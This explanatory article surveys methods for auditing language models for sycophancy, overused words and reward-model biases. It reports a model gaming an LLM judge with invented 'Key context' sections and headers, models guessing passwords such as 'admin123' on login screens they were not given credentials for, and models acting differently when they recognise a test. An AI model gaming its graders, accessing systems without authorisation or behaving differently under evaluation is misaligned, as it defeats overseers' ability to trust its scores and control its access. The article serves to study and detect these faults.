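The judge rates the transcripts on several dozen dimensions, with scores up to 10. One is sycophancy, which Anthropic defines as unprompted excessive praise, agreement or contrition. With few exceptions, the judge scores every transcript on every dimension, so it rates even a conversation about personal finance for political propaganda. The average score on a dimension therefore depends on how many scenarios give the model a chance to show that behaviour. Anthropic warns that the scores are hard to interpret in absolute terms and are useful mainly for comparing models. It rated Mythos 5.1 as less sycophantic overall than its recent predecessors.

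An average also doesn't show how the behaviour is distributed. On a scale from 1 to 10, a model with a mean of 1.6 could score 2 in 60% of transcripts and 1 in the rest, which would make it slightly gushing much of the time. It could also score 10 in one transcript out of 15 and 1 in all the others, which would make it usually perfect but occasionally as bad as the scale allows. A fall in the mean from 1.8 to 1.6 is good news in either case, but a developer would want to know which kind of model it had.

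The overall mean can hide a large change that occurs in a few scenarios. If only one scenario in ten is likely to elicit flattery, a two-point rise in those scenarios raises the overall mean by 0.2.

For the same reason, users can't infer from the score how often they will be flattered. That depends heavily on what they ask about, as Vennemeyer and colleagues found when they compared moral reasoning with chemistry. Anthropic lists seven blind spots in its audit, and three are especially relevant to sycophancy and verbal tics: the scenarios do not reflect the range of real use, few of the conversations are very long, and most are in English. The audit could easily miss a habit that builds up over a hundred turns or appears only in Korean.

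The model may also behave differently because it recognises the test. To look for this, Anthropic has an investigator inspect the model's internal activity for signs of such awareness, which a judge then rates from 1 to 10. A rating of 6 or more means that the awareness appeared to influence something the model chose to do. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of audit transcripts reached that level for Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5. Its main complaint is that Anthropic barely estimated whether the awareness made the model's behaviour look better or worse, or by how much. If a model flatters less when it suspects a test, a lower sycophancy score could partly reflect better detection of tests.

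The judge may also fail to flag a phrase that all Claude models overuse, because Anthropic used an earlier Claude model, Mythos 5, to judge the Mythos 5.1 audit. Anthropic tested a related bias by telling Mythos 5.1 that a transcript of unacceptable behaviour came from Claude, which made its scores about 0.1 points more lenient out of 10. This small effect should largely cancel out when Anthropic compares one Claude model with another. But the test measured favouritism towards the Claude name, and Claude models could share stylistic preferences without that favouritism.

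### How many responses a check needs

Suppose a habit occurs in a share $p$ of responses, and a check covers $n$ independent responses. The chance of seeing the habit at least once is

$$1 - (1-p)^n.$$

Setting this to 95% and solving for $n$ gives roughly $3/p$. A habit that appears in 1% of responses therefore takes about 300 responses to detect, and one that appears in 0.1% takes about 3,000. An auditor who reads 3,000 responses without finding an example can say with 95% confidence that the incidence is below about 0.1%, at least for prompts like those in the sample.

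A single mention of a goblin in 300 responses looks like a joke, though. If a fraction $p$ of responses mention goblins, a reviewer needs to read about $6.3/p$ responses for a 95% chance of seeing at least three that do, roughly twice as many as for at least one.

Comparing two models takes more still. Suppose the incidence rises from $p_1$ in the old model to $p_2$ in the new one. A standard approximation for the number of responses needed from each model is

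$$n \approx \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_2 - p_1)^2}.$$

Here 1.96 corresponds to a 5% risk of a false alarm when nothing has changed, and 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a real change (80% power). If "goblin" had started out in 0.1% of responses, the 175% rise after the launch of GPT-5.1 would have taken it to 0.275%, and the formula gives about 9,600 responses per model. At that sample size, around 10 responses from the old model and 26 from the new one would contain the word.

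| Starting incidence | Responses to see the habit once | Responses to see it three times | Responses per model to detect a 175% rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | 630 | 940 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 6,300 | 9,600 |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | 63,000 | 96,000 |

If the word had initially appeared in one response in a million, the comparison would take about 9.6 million responses from each model. A company with ChatGPT's traffic can collect that many after a launch but would struggle to produce them beforehand. This is one reason users find habits that reviewers miss. Reviewers would need a pre-release sample of 300,000 responses to find a habit that appears in one in 100,000, but if 500 million people each received one response in a week, about 5,000 of them would see it.

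All these figures assume that the responses are independent, and ten answers to the same prompt usually resemble each other. With $m$ answers per prompt and a correlation of $\rho$ between them, $n$ responses are worth only about

$$\frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. If an auditor collects 3,000 responses by running 300 prompts ten times each, and the correlation is 0.5, the sample is worth about 545. More prompts would usually be a better use of the money than more repeats.

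### Sampling one setting at a time

Random sampling is inefficient when a habit is confined to one setting. If a habit occurs in 1% of responses in a setting as small as Nerdy, with 2.5% of traffic, and nowhere else, it occurs in 0.025% of all responses. An auditor would then need about 12,000 random responses for a 95% chance of seeing it, but only about 300 if they sampled the setting directly.

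Statisticians call this stratification, which means dividing the population into groups and sampling each one separately. It requires few responses as long as there are few groups. Ten personalities at 300 responses each come to 3,000, a quarter of the random sample. But covering every combination of those personalities with 20 languages and 10 kinds of task would create 2,000 groups and raise the total to 600,000 responses.

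Someone therefore has to choose which settings to check, and Anthropic's scenario list is one way to do that. The list includes many situations that a random sample of ordinary use would rarely include, but the audit examines each one only briefly. If a habit appears in 1% of responses to one particular scenario, the chance of seeing it is about 2% with two responses and about 40% with fifty. The audit is much better at finding behaviour that is common within a scenario or recurs across many.

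### False alarms

Adding more features to a check also produces more false alarms. If an auditor compares two models on 500 words and phrases, testing each at the 5% level, about 25 will appear to have changed even if none has. If five really have changed and the tests have 80% power, the check will find about four of them along with about 25 false alarms, so only about one flag in seven will be genuine.

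A stricter threshold solves the problem of false alarms. Dividing the 5% by the 500 tests gives a threshold of 0.01% for each feature, which keeps the chance of any false alarm across all the tests below 5%. But detecting the rise from 0.1% to 0.275% then takes about 27,400 responses per model instead of 9,600.

The auditor can also retest the flagged features on a fresh sample, which at the 5% level cuts the 25 false alarms to one or two. The two samples total 19,200 responses per model, fewer than the strict threshold needs, but a real change must pass both tests, so the chance of catching it falls from 80% to 64%. For verbal tics this is often a good trade, because an auditor can read the few surviving examples in context and discard the ones that make sense.

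### Fixed lists, open search and human impressions

The sycophancy in the GPT-4o update was common enough for users to notice within two days, but OpenAI had no release test that measured it, so a larger sample would not have helped. This is a reason to test for a fixed list of known problems. Developers can decide in advance what result would block a launch, rather than argue about it when a release is due and the other numbers look good. A short list also produces few false alarms, and using the same tests each time lets developers compare a model with its predecessors.

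The goblins are a reason to look more widely, because no reasonable list drawn up in 2025 would have included them. Anthropic's audit is a compromise between the two approaches. The investigator can improvise, but the judge scores a fixed set of dimensions, and the Mythos 5.1 card has none for overuse of favorite words. It does have one for "fun or funny behavior", so a moderate number of goblin mentions might have improved a model's results.

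Fixed lists also become less informative with use. A developer who repeatedly picks the candidate with the best score will tend to favour models whose faults lie outside the list, even if nobody trains on the scenarios. Anthropic described Opus 5 as its best model yet on the audit in July 2026, and Opus 5.5 replaced it as the best in September. The improvement may be entirely real, or this kind of selection may explain part of it. New scenarios reduce the problem, as does open-ended search. Automated methods such as SURF look for prompts that trigger misplaced habits, so an auditor doesn't have to write every scenario in advance.

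People are good at noticing things that nobody listed, but their impressions need checking. On 30 November 2026, a user of the forum Hacker News complained that Opus 5.5 was condescending. The same day, micjm's *Opus 5.5 is the most condescending model* (2026) tested the complaint on about 3,000 pairs of messages from contests between AI agents. The blogger removed the models' names, had a grader called Jev pick the more condescending message in each pair, and combined the results into a chess-style ranking. Opus 5.5 ranked as the most condescending of the 12 models.

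The ranking supports the complaint, although the most condescending of 12 models may still be only mildly condescending. Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5.1 also scored condescension, but it compared Claude models with each other, so it could not have shown how they compare with other companies' models. micjm also found that more condescending models tended to do better on the site's main leaderboard, with a correlation of 0.57 and a p-value of 0.052, and concluded that the effect "looks real". That conclusion is premature with only 12 models. If there were no real link, a correlation at least that strong would still appear about once in 20 attempts, and people exploring data this way usually try more than one idea.

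While training Mythos 5.1, Anthropic turned an observation about a more serious habit than condescension into a standing test. Early in the run, staff reading rollouts by hand noticed that some computer-use tasks showed the model a login screen without giving it a password. Training was rewarding the model for guessing common passwords, such as "admin123". Staff then built a test from new tasks without this flaw and ran it on Anthropic's released models as well. Every model tried to guess the login details in every rollout.

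Anthropic then examined all the computer-use environments in the training mix and found that about half either encouraged cheating or made it possible. It had tested new environments for such loopholes before using them, but with older models that were not capable enough to find some of the loopholes. It also had not retested older environments after improving its tests.

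## Counting overused words and phrases

OpenAI could count uses of the word "goblin" only because a researcher happened to notice it, and nobody would have put it on a list in advance. Researchers at Florida State University have been working on a more systematic way to find overused words. They started in 2024 with a list partly chosen by hand, and by 2026 they had a method that needs no list.

### Twenty-one focal words

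Juzek and Ward (2024), in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, looked for words that had spread through scientific writing because scientists were using ChatGPT. They worked with PubMed, a database of biomedical abstracts, in three steps:

1. They compared word frequencies in 2020 and 2024 and found about 7,300 significant increases. Starting with the steepest, they struck out words with an obvious explanation, such as "omicron", until they had 50 unexplained ones.
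2. They had ChatGPT-3.5 summarise 10,000 abstracts from 2020 and write new abstracts from the summaries. They then listed the words that ChatGPT used significantly more than the human authors had.
3. They kept the words that appeared on both lists.

This left 21 "focal words", including "delve", "intricate" and "underscore". The first step depends on the researchers' judgement about which increases need explaining. The method also misses any word that ChatGPT overuses but scientists delete before publishing.

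Juzek and Ward then looked for the cause. The training data seemed an unlikely one, because the focal words were far rarer in news, Wikipedia and other scientific abstracts than in ChatGPT's writing. However, nobody outside OpenAI knows exactly what the model was trained on. Samples of English from different countries did not support the popular theory that "delve" came from raters who spoke Nigerian English.

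One test of whether the model's architecture caused the overuse compared how well two versions of Meta's Llama 2 predicted the abstracts, with lower scores meaning better prediction. The base model scored almost the same on human abstracts (1.616) as on ChatGPT's (1.633), while the chat version scored 1.051 on human abstracts and 0.886 on ChatGPT's. Since the two versions share an architecture, the difference probably comes from later training. But later training includes both supervised fine-tuning and learning from preferences, and the test doesn't separate their effects. It also doesn't isolate the 21 overused words, because ChatGPT's abstracts differ from human ones in other ways too.

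201 people in India chose between abstracts with and without focal words. They showed no significant preference overall, but where "delve" appeared in the first sentence, they preferred the version without focal words. The test was unfair because ChatGPT had to include the assigned words whether or not they suited the content.

### A second test of preferences

Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, looked for overused words in a model's own output by comparing how the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 continued 9,853 abstracts. "Nuanced" rose from 0.6 uses per million words in the base model's text to 51.4 in the instruction-tuned model's. "Radar" also rose sharply, but only because a few abstracts were about radar and the base model's continuations strayed from the subject.

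The researchers then had Llama write hundreds of versions of the same abstracts and picked 30 pairs of similar length in which one version contained many more of the favoured words. They recruited raters mostly from African countries because AI companies often recruit in the Global South. The raters chose the word-heavy version in 52.4% of 4,039 ratings. A reward model that reproduced this preference would score the word-heavy version about 0.1 points higher, and reinforcement learning can build on such a small advantage.

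The evidence for the preference is weaker than it looks. In the main test, chance would produce a result this strong less than one time in 100, but the test treats every rating as independent even though each person rated up to 20 pairs. A second analysis accounts for differences between people and between pairs. It also estimates the preference at 52.4%, but the paper tests that figure against zero instead of 50%, which would mean no preference. Against 50%, the published numbers give a z-score of about 1.5, which chance would produce about one time in eight. Raters may also have liked other features that came with the favoured words. Juzek and Ward concluded only that human feedback "could be a primary source" of the overuse.

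### A method without a list

Juzek, Ming and Hernandez (2026), in *Fully Automated Identification of Lexical Alignment and Preference-Stage Shifts*, removed the hand selection. Their method has four steps:

1. Sample 42,000 PubMed abstracts from 2012 to 2021, before ChatGPT, and split each one near the middle.
2. Give the first half to the base and instruction-tuned versions of six open models (Falcon, Gemma, Llama, Mistral, OLMo and Yi) and have each write a continuation.
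3. Clean the human and model continuations by the same rules and reduce each word to its dictionary form and part of speech, so that "delves" and "delved" count as one verb.
4. Take a window of 50 words from the same relative position in each continuation and record which words occur in it at least once.

Because the window is fixed, a long continuation has no more chances to contain a word than a short one. Recording whether a word appears, rather than how often, keeps one repetitive abstract from dominating the result.

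Suppose a word $w$ occurs in $c_S(w)$ of the $R$ windows from source $S$, which can be the human text ($H$), the base model ($B$) or the instruction-tuned model ($I$). Its prevalence is

$$\ell_S(w) = \frac{c_S(w) + \tfrac{1}{2}}{R+1},$$

where the added half steadies the estimate for rare words. The Lexical Alignment Score (LAS) of a model $M$ is the difference between its prevalence and the human one:

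$$\mathrm{LAS}_M(w) = \ell_M(w) - \ell_H(w).$$

A positive score means overuse. The Triangulated Preference Shift (TPS) estimates how much of the overuse arose after the base stage:

$$\mathrm{TPS}(w) = \min\{\ell_I - \ell_H,\; \ell_I - \ell_B\} - \max\{0,\; \ell_B - \ell_H\}.$$

If a word occurs in 10% of human windows, 12% of the base model's and 20% of the instruction-tuned model's, the instruction-tuned model's LAS for that word is 0.10. Its TPS is the smaller of 0.10 and 0.08, minus the base model's overuse of 0.02, which gives 0.06.

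Simple subtraction would attribute 0.08 to later training. The TPS is lower because it deducts the base model's overuse twice, and the formula simplifies to

$$\mathrm{TPS}(w) = \mathrm{LAS}_I(w) - 2\max\{0,\; \mathrm{LAS}_B(w)\}.$$

This makes the score conservative. If the base model had used the word in 18% of windows, the TPS would be −0.06, even though later training had raised the rate by two percentage points.

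### What the scores found

"These" was the most overused word on average across the six instruction-tuned models, with a LAS of 0.162. Among nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs, the most overused were "suggest", "finding" and "furthermore". Most of the overused words are already common in scientific writing, and the models used them even more often.

Words with similar LAS values can have different TPS values. "Suggest" had a LAS of 0.093 in the instruction-tuned models but 0.096 in the base models, so its TPS is about −0.10 and later training doesn't explain its overuse. "Furthermore" had a LAS of 0.077 and a TPS of 0.075, so nearly all of its overuse appeared after the base stage. "Additionally", "highlight" and "crucial" also had high TPS values.

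When Juzek and colleagues compared all words, the instruction-tuned version was closer to human writing than the base version in five of the six model families. When they compared only content words, that advantage shrank or reversed in all five, and the base version was closer in four of the six. Their automatically generated list of overused words included 240 of the 291 AI-associated words that Kobak and colleagues had compiled with manual filtering, which is good evidence that the automatic method finds the same phenomenon.

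Despite its name, the TPS measures the combined effect of supervised fine-tuning and preference training, because the instruction-tuned models had gone through both. A developer could separate the two effects by running the same comparison on a checkpoint saved between the two stages. Outsiders can't run the comparison on ChatGPT because OpenAI has released no base version of its models since GPT-4.

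Both scores also favour common words. If "goblin" rose from 0.1% of windows to 0.275%, its LAS would be 0.00175, about a fortieth of the score for "furthermore". Ranking words by ratio would move "goblin" up the list, but also accidents like "radar", so somebody would have to read the examples.

### Whether the word belongs there

A high score doesn't mean that a word is out of place. Wu and colleagues therefore propose two measures, calculated separately for each model, language and kind of task. The incidence of a pattern $p$ in $N$ responses is

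$$I_p = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\{p \text{ occurs in response } i\}.$$

For the second measure, annotators read each response that contains the pattern. They set $A_{i,p}$ to 1 if at least one occurrence is unnecessary or inappropriate, and to 0 otherwise. The contextually unwarranted incidence is

$$U_p = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\{p \text{ occurs in response } i\}\,A_{i,p}.$$

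Suppose one model uses "crucial" in 80 of 1,000 answers, and annotators object to the word in 30 of them. Its incidence is 8% and its unwarranted incidence is 3%. A second model uses the word in 50 of 1,000 answers, and annotators object to it in 45. The second model looks better by incidence (5% against 8%) but has a higher unwarranted incidence (4.5% against 3%).

Wu and colleagues want human baselines that match the model's text in register and purpose, since an encyclopedia article and a supportive chat follow different norms. The PubMed continuations match unusually well because a person and a model both finished the same abstract. A close match is harder to find for everyday writing. *SlopBench* (Roongta, Gaddipati and Huynh, 2026) compared emails from 18 models with those of Enron employees, and the models' social posts with tweets from 2009. The models used far more em dashes, but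 part of the gap may come from people's keyboard habits at the time.

The review also recommends finding candidate patterns in one sample and testing them in another to remove false positives. A list learned from one model or genre needs checking on others too, and it may go out of date. In *SlopBench*, the typical model used "delve" and "tapestry" no more than people did in any of the four kinds of writing tested. An audit that relied on the overused words that were well known in 2024 would have passed most of these models.

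### Constructions and other languages

Some habits can't be identified by a single word. *Antislop* (2025) extends automatic counting to phrases of two or three words, but leaves out stop words, which are common words that carry little meaning alone. Lists of stop words usually include "not" and "but", so this method would struggle to find a sentence pattern like "This is not a course. It is a journey of transformation".

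That example comes from Boggia (2026), in *Artificial Epanorthosis*. Epanorthosis is the classical name for correcting oneself for effect. Boggia counts its occurrences per 10,000 words and divides the model's rate by the human rate for the same genre. The result is an index, where 1 means the two rates are equal.

Three Claude models scored about 2.2 in speeches, with 33.5 uses per 10,000 words against 14.9 in human speeches. In informal answers to questions they scored 0.2, with 1.3 uses against 8.2. In encyclopedic and journalistic writing they were close to the human rate. A single average would have hidden both the excess and the shortage. Neither difference is statistically significant after correcting for testing seven genres. The human speeches also date from the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, so part of the difference in speeches may come from changes in style since then.

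The counting is also unreliable. Boggia checked an Italian version of the detector against hand-labelled passages. In model text, 82% of its hits were genuine corrections, but in human text only 17% were, because people mostly used the same words for ordinary contrasts. If the English detector made errors at the same rates, which nobody has checked, the speeches would contain about 27 genuine corrections per 10,000 words from models and 2.5 from people. The gap would then be elevenfold instead of twofold, and the shortage in informal answers would almost disappear. An auditor who counts a construction automatically therefore needs to check the detector on both model and human text.

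The habit also varies by language. In Italian argumentative essays, the Claude models used the figure 56.9 times per 10,000 words, nearly five times the human rate of about 12. In English, their index for arguments was only 1.3. The Italian human rate comes from a single author, the eighteenth-century jurist Cesare Beccaria, so the true gap could be quite different. Boggia suspects preference training is the cause, but did not compare base models with tuned ones.

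*Not X, but When* (2026) studies a similar construction in Mandarin. Models available through commercial APIs used it 2.38 to 8.68 times per 10,000 characters, compared with 0.942 in human writing. Ten of the 12 open checkpoints tested, which came from different stages of training, used it less than 0.5 times per 10,000 characters. Because the construction was mostly absent from the open models, they can't be used to show which stage introduced it in the commercial ones.

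An auditor can't find a model's overused Chinese words and phrases by translating an English word list. Written Chinese has no spaces between words, so even a simple count depends on rules for dividing the text into words. Wu and colleagues recommend keeping the original text alongside any translation and using annotators who know both the language and the task.

### Openings, punctuation and layout

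Checking where phrases occur can reveal a habit that overall frequency hides. Roongta and colleagues gave each model the same task up to ten times and compared the first five words of its answers. About nine in ten of Mistral Large's answers opened identically, compared with about a third of DeepSeek V4 Pro's. Removing greetings such as "Hi Carol" hardly changed Mistral's result.

*Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) applies a similar count to the first four words of sentences in stories. Human reviewers agreed that 94% of the top 80 candidates in English and Spanish were clichés. The others were conventions of the genre, such as "once upon a time".

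Punctuation is just as easy to count. *The Last Fingerprint* (2026) found 10.62 em dashes per 1,000 words from GPT-4.1 and 9.09 from Claude Opus 4.6, but none from Meta's Llama models. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B did produce 0.49 per 1,000 words, so later training had removed them from that model's output.

Counts of headers and bullet points helped solve a more serious case in April 2026. *When the Judge Gets Played* (Su, 2026) describes 16 reinforcement learning runs, covering four models and four mixes of reward. In one run, a small model, Qwen3-4B, trained on factual questions from HotpotQA while GPT-4o compared its answers with the correct ones. After about 400 training steps, the model's score on SimpleQA, a set of questions it had never trained on, jumped from around 5% to around 95%. No other run showed anything similar.

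Su checked 150 of the answers at the end of training. GPT-4o marked 31.3% as correct, but only 6.7% contained the right answer. The post does not explain why 31.3% is so far below the 95% on the training chart, but both figures are much too high. Grading the same answers five times gave nearly the same result each time, so the judge's errors were consistent.

The change was visible in simple formatting statistics. On HotpotQA, 59% of the model's answers contained third-level headers, compared with at most 22% in any other run. A section labelled "Key context", whose contents the model invented, appeared in 55% of answers, compared with at most 13% in any other run.

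To test whether layout had raised the scores, Su had GPT-4o add headers and bullets to answers from several models without changing their content. Scores rose by 7 to 13 points for the models that had not learned to format answers this way. The untrained Qwen3-4B, for example, went from 5.3% to 17.3% on SimpleQA. The model that had learned to do so gained 10 points on SimpleQA but lost 4 on HotpotQA, and with a different rewriter it lost points on both. Su did not report whether the right answer appeared more often after rewriting, so the rewriters may have added some facts. Still, the statistics and the rewriting test together are strong evidence that the judge was rewarding layout.

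Su replaced the judge's long instructions with a five-line instruction to check only whether the two answers meant the same thing, and has not seen the problem since. That is encouraging, but the problem had appeared in only one of 16 runs. If that was its usual rate, it would take about 48 runs without the problem to be 95% confident that the new judge had made a difference, and Su gives no count beyond "many more".

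### Comparing outputs without choosing features

All these counts require someone to decide what to count. In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025) use another model to find the features to count. A "reader" model, Llama 3.3 70B, processes each response. A sparse autoencoder, a small network trained for this purpose, then separates the reader's internal activity into about 65,000 features. Many correspond to something a person can recognise, such as a sarcastic tone or a request for clarification. A language model labels each feature from examples.

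To compare two models, the researchers give them the same prompts, calculate the share of each model's responses in which each feature is active, and rank the features by the difference. A language model condenses the top 200 features into at most ten hypotheses, and an LLM judge checks every response against each hypothesis. The method essentially compares incidence, using a much longer list of features than anyone could write by hand. It needs only the responses, so outsiders can use it on commercial models.

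On 1,000 chat prompts, the method showed that Grok-4 pointed out ambiguities 20 percentage points more often than nine other leading models and invited further interaction 46 points more often. Asking a language model to read the responses and directly describe the differences cost two to eight times as much and turned up smaller differences. The researchers also compared successive OpenAI models and found that personalised offers of further help began with GPT-4.1.

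The list is long but incomplete. The autoencoder can detect only features it learned from its training data, and the researchers' version had lost some features related to harmful content. It also could not process texts longer than 2,048 tokens, so it would miss a habit that appears late in a long conversation. The final check depends on an LLM judge, which can have biases.

The same features can link a habit to its source. Jiang and colleagues searched 10,000 examples from the public fine-tuning data for Tülu 3, an open model, for prompt features that co-occurred with unexpected response features. Mathematical prompts co-occurred with "hope" in the responses, because many answers to maths problems contained the phrase "I hope it is correct". The dataset's creators had asked for that phrase when they had a model write the examples. A language model given the same data had missed the connection.

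The researchers then wrote new prompts to test whether Tülu 3 had learned the phrase. The model used it especially for problems with several parts and a named character, and sometimes in answers to coding questions with those features. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which Meta had tuned from the same base model on different data, never used it.

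## Searching a reward model for biases before training

Developers can look for shortcuts before training a policy by testing the reward model, whereas counting words in a model's responses can reveal a shortcut only after the model has learned it. In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) built an automatic search for such biases and ran it on Skywork-V2-8B, an open reward model that led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard at the time. The search needs only the reward model's scores, not access to its internals. Among other biases, it found that the model often scored a response higher when its words were separated by three spaces.

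### Pairs that differ in one attribute

Wang and colleagues have a language model rewrite a response to add one attribute and change as little else as possible. This produces a counterfactual pair, which is two responses to the same prompt that differ mainly in that attribute. They use these pairs because comparing the scores of ordinary responses with and without an attribute has two problems. The attribute may simply accompany good answers, as "in a nutshell" did in the home repair example, and some attributes are too rare to compare this way.

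The bias strength of a reward model $R$ towards an attribute $A$ is the average difference in score within such pairs:

$$R(A) = \mathbb{E}\big[R(x, y_{A=1}) - R(x, y_{A=0})\big],$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y_{A=1}$ is the response with the attribute and $y_{A=0}$ is the one without it. If adding a phrase changes the score by +0.6, +0.3 and −0.3 in three pairs, its bias strength is 0.2.

A reward model should prefer some attributes, such as correctness, so a positive bias strength isn't necessarily a fault. An LLM judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, therefore compares the same pairs. Its win rate $J(A)$ is the share of pairs in which it picks the response with the attribute, with ties counting as half. An attribute is a bias if $R(A) > 0$ and $J(A) < 0.5$, meaning the reward model favors it and the judge disfavors it.

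The method depends on the rewriter changing only what it should. Wang and colleagues use three rewriters from different companies (GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast) because they are less likely to all make the same accidental change.

To save money, the researchers usually used the original response as the version without the attribute, so only one response in each pair had passed through a rewriter. If the reward model generally gives the rewriter's style higher scores, that adds to the measured bias strength. In their study of five biases, Bharadwaj and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing two rewritten versions. A model first added the attribute, then rewrote the result to remove it.

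### How the search works

Wang and colleagues wrote 20 topics, ranging from Python debugging to the meaning of dreams, and had language models invent user prompts for each. The search then goes through five steps for each topic:

1. Six open models, with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, answer the prompts, and the reward model scores the answers.
2. A language model reads several scored answers to the same prompt and proposes attributes that might explain the differences in score.
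3. GPT-5 mini adds each attribute to a sample of responses, and the reward model and the judge evaluate the resulting pairs.
4. The program keeps the most promising attributes, and a language model writes four variations of each. Both the survivors and the variations return to step 3 with new prompts.
5. After five rounds of testing, up to ten attributes go on to validation, which uses held-out prompts and all three rewriters.

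In step 2, the researchers reverse the scores, so that the answers the reward model scored highest appear to be the worst. They then ask the language model what the low-scoring answers have in common, which encourages it to look for faults. They don't tell it that the search is about reward models, because it might then just list well-known biases.

Step 4 balances two goals, a high bias strength and a low judge win rate. The program first drops some of the attributes that do worst on each measure, then favours those that no other attribute beats on both.

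### From a typing error to triple spaces

One of the 20 topics covered requests for the assistant's opinion on political events or figures. A sampled answer on this topic contained a typing error, and the language model proposed "minor spelling or typographical errors" as an attribute. The reward model penalized such errors, with a bias strength of −0.40, and the judge's win rate was 0.06. A variation, repeated or doubled words, scored lower on both measures, at −0.76 and 0.00.

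The next variation was extra spacing between words, which raised the reward model's score (+0.91) but had a judge win rate of only 0.22. This led to triple spaces, with figures of +0.41 and 0.03. These are rough figures from small batches of prompts. In the final test on unseen prompts, triple spaces had a bias strength of 1.00 to 1.27, depending on the rewriter, and a judge win rate of 0.02.

The program kept the typing errors despite their negative bias strength because it also selects for attributes that the judge rates very poorly. A search that discarded every attribute with a negative bias strength would have dropped them immediately and never found the preference for triple spaces. Comparing the natural features of sampled responses would also have missed this preference, because none of the responses sampled for these prompts had triple spaces.

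### Seventeen candidates, ten confirmed

Seventeen candidates from 7 of the 20 topics passed validation and a manual check. The validation included a correction for testing many attributes. In the final test, both the reward model's preference and the judge's dislike had to hold for at least two of the three rewriters, and ten candidates passed. The table shows four of these and two that failed, with results for GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast, in that order.

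| Attribute | Topic | Bias strength | Judge win rate | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triple spaces between words | Political opinions | 1.27, 1.20, 1.00 | 0.02, 0.02, 0.02 | Yes |
| Unsourced quotation from a named official or agency | Made-up events | 1.29, 1.24, 1.10 | 0.18, 0.14, 0.08 | Yes |
| Suggesting a mental health professional if the topic causes distress | Conspiracy theories | 2.80, 3.20, 2.46 | 0.21, 0.26, 0.17 | Yes |
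| Describing mistakes that get people caught | Unethical behaviour | 1.87, 1.57, 0.12 | 0.23, 0.57, 0.21 | Yes |
| Ending with "Hope this helps!" | Python debugging | 0.96, 0.93, 0.88 | 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 | No |
| Long bullets instead of short, punchy lines | TikTok ideas | 6.37, 0.27, 0.99 | 0.33, 0.18, 0.27 | No |

The long bullets show why more than one rewriter is necessary. GPT-5 mini's versions raised the score by 6.37 points, but the other two rewriters' raised it by less than a point. The search used only GPT-5 mini as a rewriter, so it tended to select attributes that scored well when GPT-5 mini added them, whatever the reason.

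The final test also has a gap, because it checks the reward model and the judge separately. For the bias involving mistakes that get people caught, only GPT-5 mini's rewrites clearly met both conditions. With Claude Haiku 4.5's rewrites, the judge agreed with the reward model, and with Grok's, the reward model had no clear preference. The same is true of another confirmed bias, encouraging people who believe in a conspiracy theory to gather evidence. The evidence for the other eight is stronger.

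Some of the biases may also be narrower or broader than their descriptions. In several of the printed examples, the original response is a bare refusal such as "I can't help with that", and the rewriter adds a sentence to it. The reward model may simply prefer a refusal that says more. Adding a neutral sentence of the same length would test this, but the paper reports no such control.

Wang and colleagues followed up on the unsourced quotations, which suggested that the reward model had a broader preference for invented facts. They wrote a new attribute by hand, covering specific but subtly false details about an event that never happened. Its bias strength was 2.52 points, which corresponds to a 93% chance of winning under the formula used to train reward models, but the judge chose the invented details in only 15.6% of pairs.

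Adding "Hope this helps!" raised the reward model's score by about 0.9 points with every rewriter, enough to increase a response's chance of winning from 50% to 71%. It didn't meet the definition of a bias because the judge rated it as neutral. But the judge compares one pair at a time, so it can't detect the repetition that would turn a friendly closing line into a verbal tic. An auditor who wants to find the next "goblin" should therefore also keep attributes that raise the reward model's score but that the judge rates as neutral.

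### Why the choice of prompts matters

Before the main search, Wang and colleagues tested their method on seven familiar formatting habits. Adding a list had a bias strength of 0.02 (margin of error 0.14) on 512 prompts from a broad mixture of datasets, but 2.30 on 64 prompts asking for how-to guides to everyday tasks.

An audit that used only the broad prompts would have found no bias for or against lists in the reward model. If how-to requests made up 5% of the broad mixture and there were no bias on the other prompts, they would raise the average by only $0.05 \times 2.30 = 0.115$, which is within the margin of error.

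Opposite preferences can also cancel out across topics. When the researchers tested triple spaces on all 20 topics, the bias strength ranged from +2.37 for conspiracy theories to −3.68 for workplace emails. It was positive for 13 topics and negative for seven, and the plain average was only 0.07, so an auditor who pooled the topics would probably have missed the bias.

Auditors therefore need to test topics separately and choose topics that resemble the prompts the policy will train on. Twenty topics leave many kinds of request uncovered, and invented prompts may differ from what real users write. A preference confined to one topic can still matter elsewhere if the habit spreads, as the goblin habit probably did.

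The preference for lists in how-to guides isn't necessarily a fault, because numbered steps suit a recipe or a repair. The researchers also reported only the reward model's scores in this test, not the judge's choices.

### Five rounds or one

Wang and colleagues also tested whether repeated rounds improved the search. They compared three searches that each tried 320 attributes per topic. One ran for five rounds with four variations of each surviving attribute, one ran for three rounds with eight variations, and one tried all 320 at once. They scored each search by adding up the bias strengths of the attributes that passed validation, giving less credit to an attribute that resembled a stronger one.

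The five-round search did best, followed by the three-round search. This fits the triple-space example, which the search reached after several variations. But the researchers ran each search only once because of the cost, and only six topics produced any attributes that passed. They say firm conclusions would need more runs.

Retesting may also explain part of the advantage. In the longer searches, surviving attributes are retested on new prompts every round, so one that did well by luck is likely to drop out. The single-round search picks its ten finalists from 320 using one batch, so more of them are likely to be flukes that fail validation. Comparing the five-round search with a single-round search that retested its best candidates would separate the two explanations.

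### What the search is likely to miss

To find out what the search misses, the researchers planted biases in a reward model and checked whether the first set of proposals included them. They used three attributes that a program can detect: section headers, lists, and opening with a word like "Sure". They added a bonus to the score when the attribute was present, and used a second copy of the model, with a matching penalty, in place of the judge.

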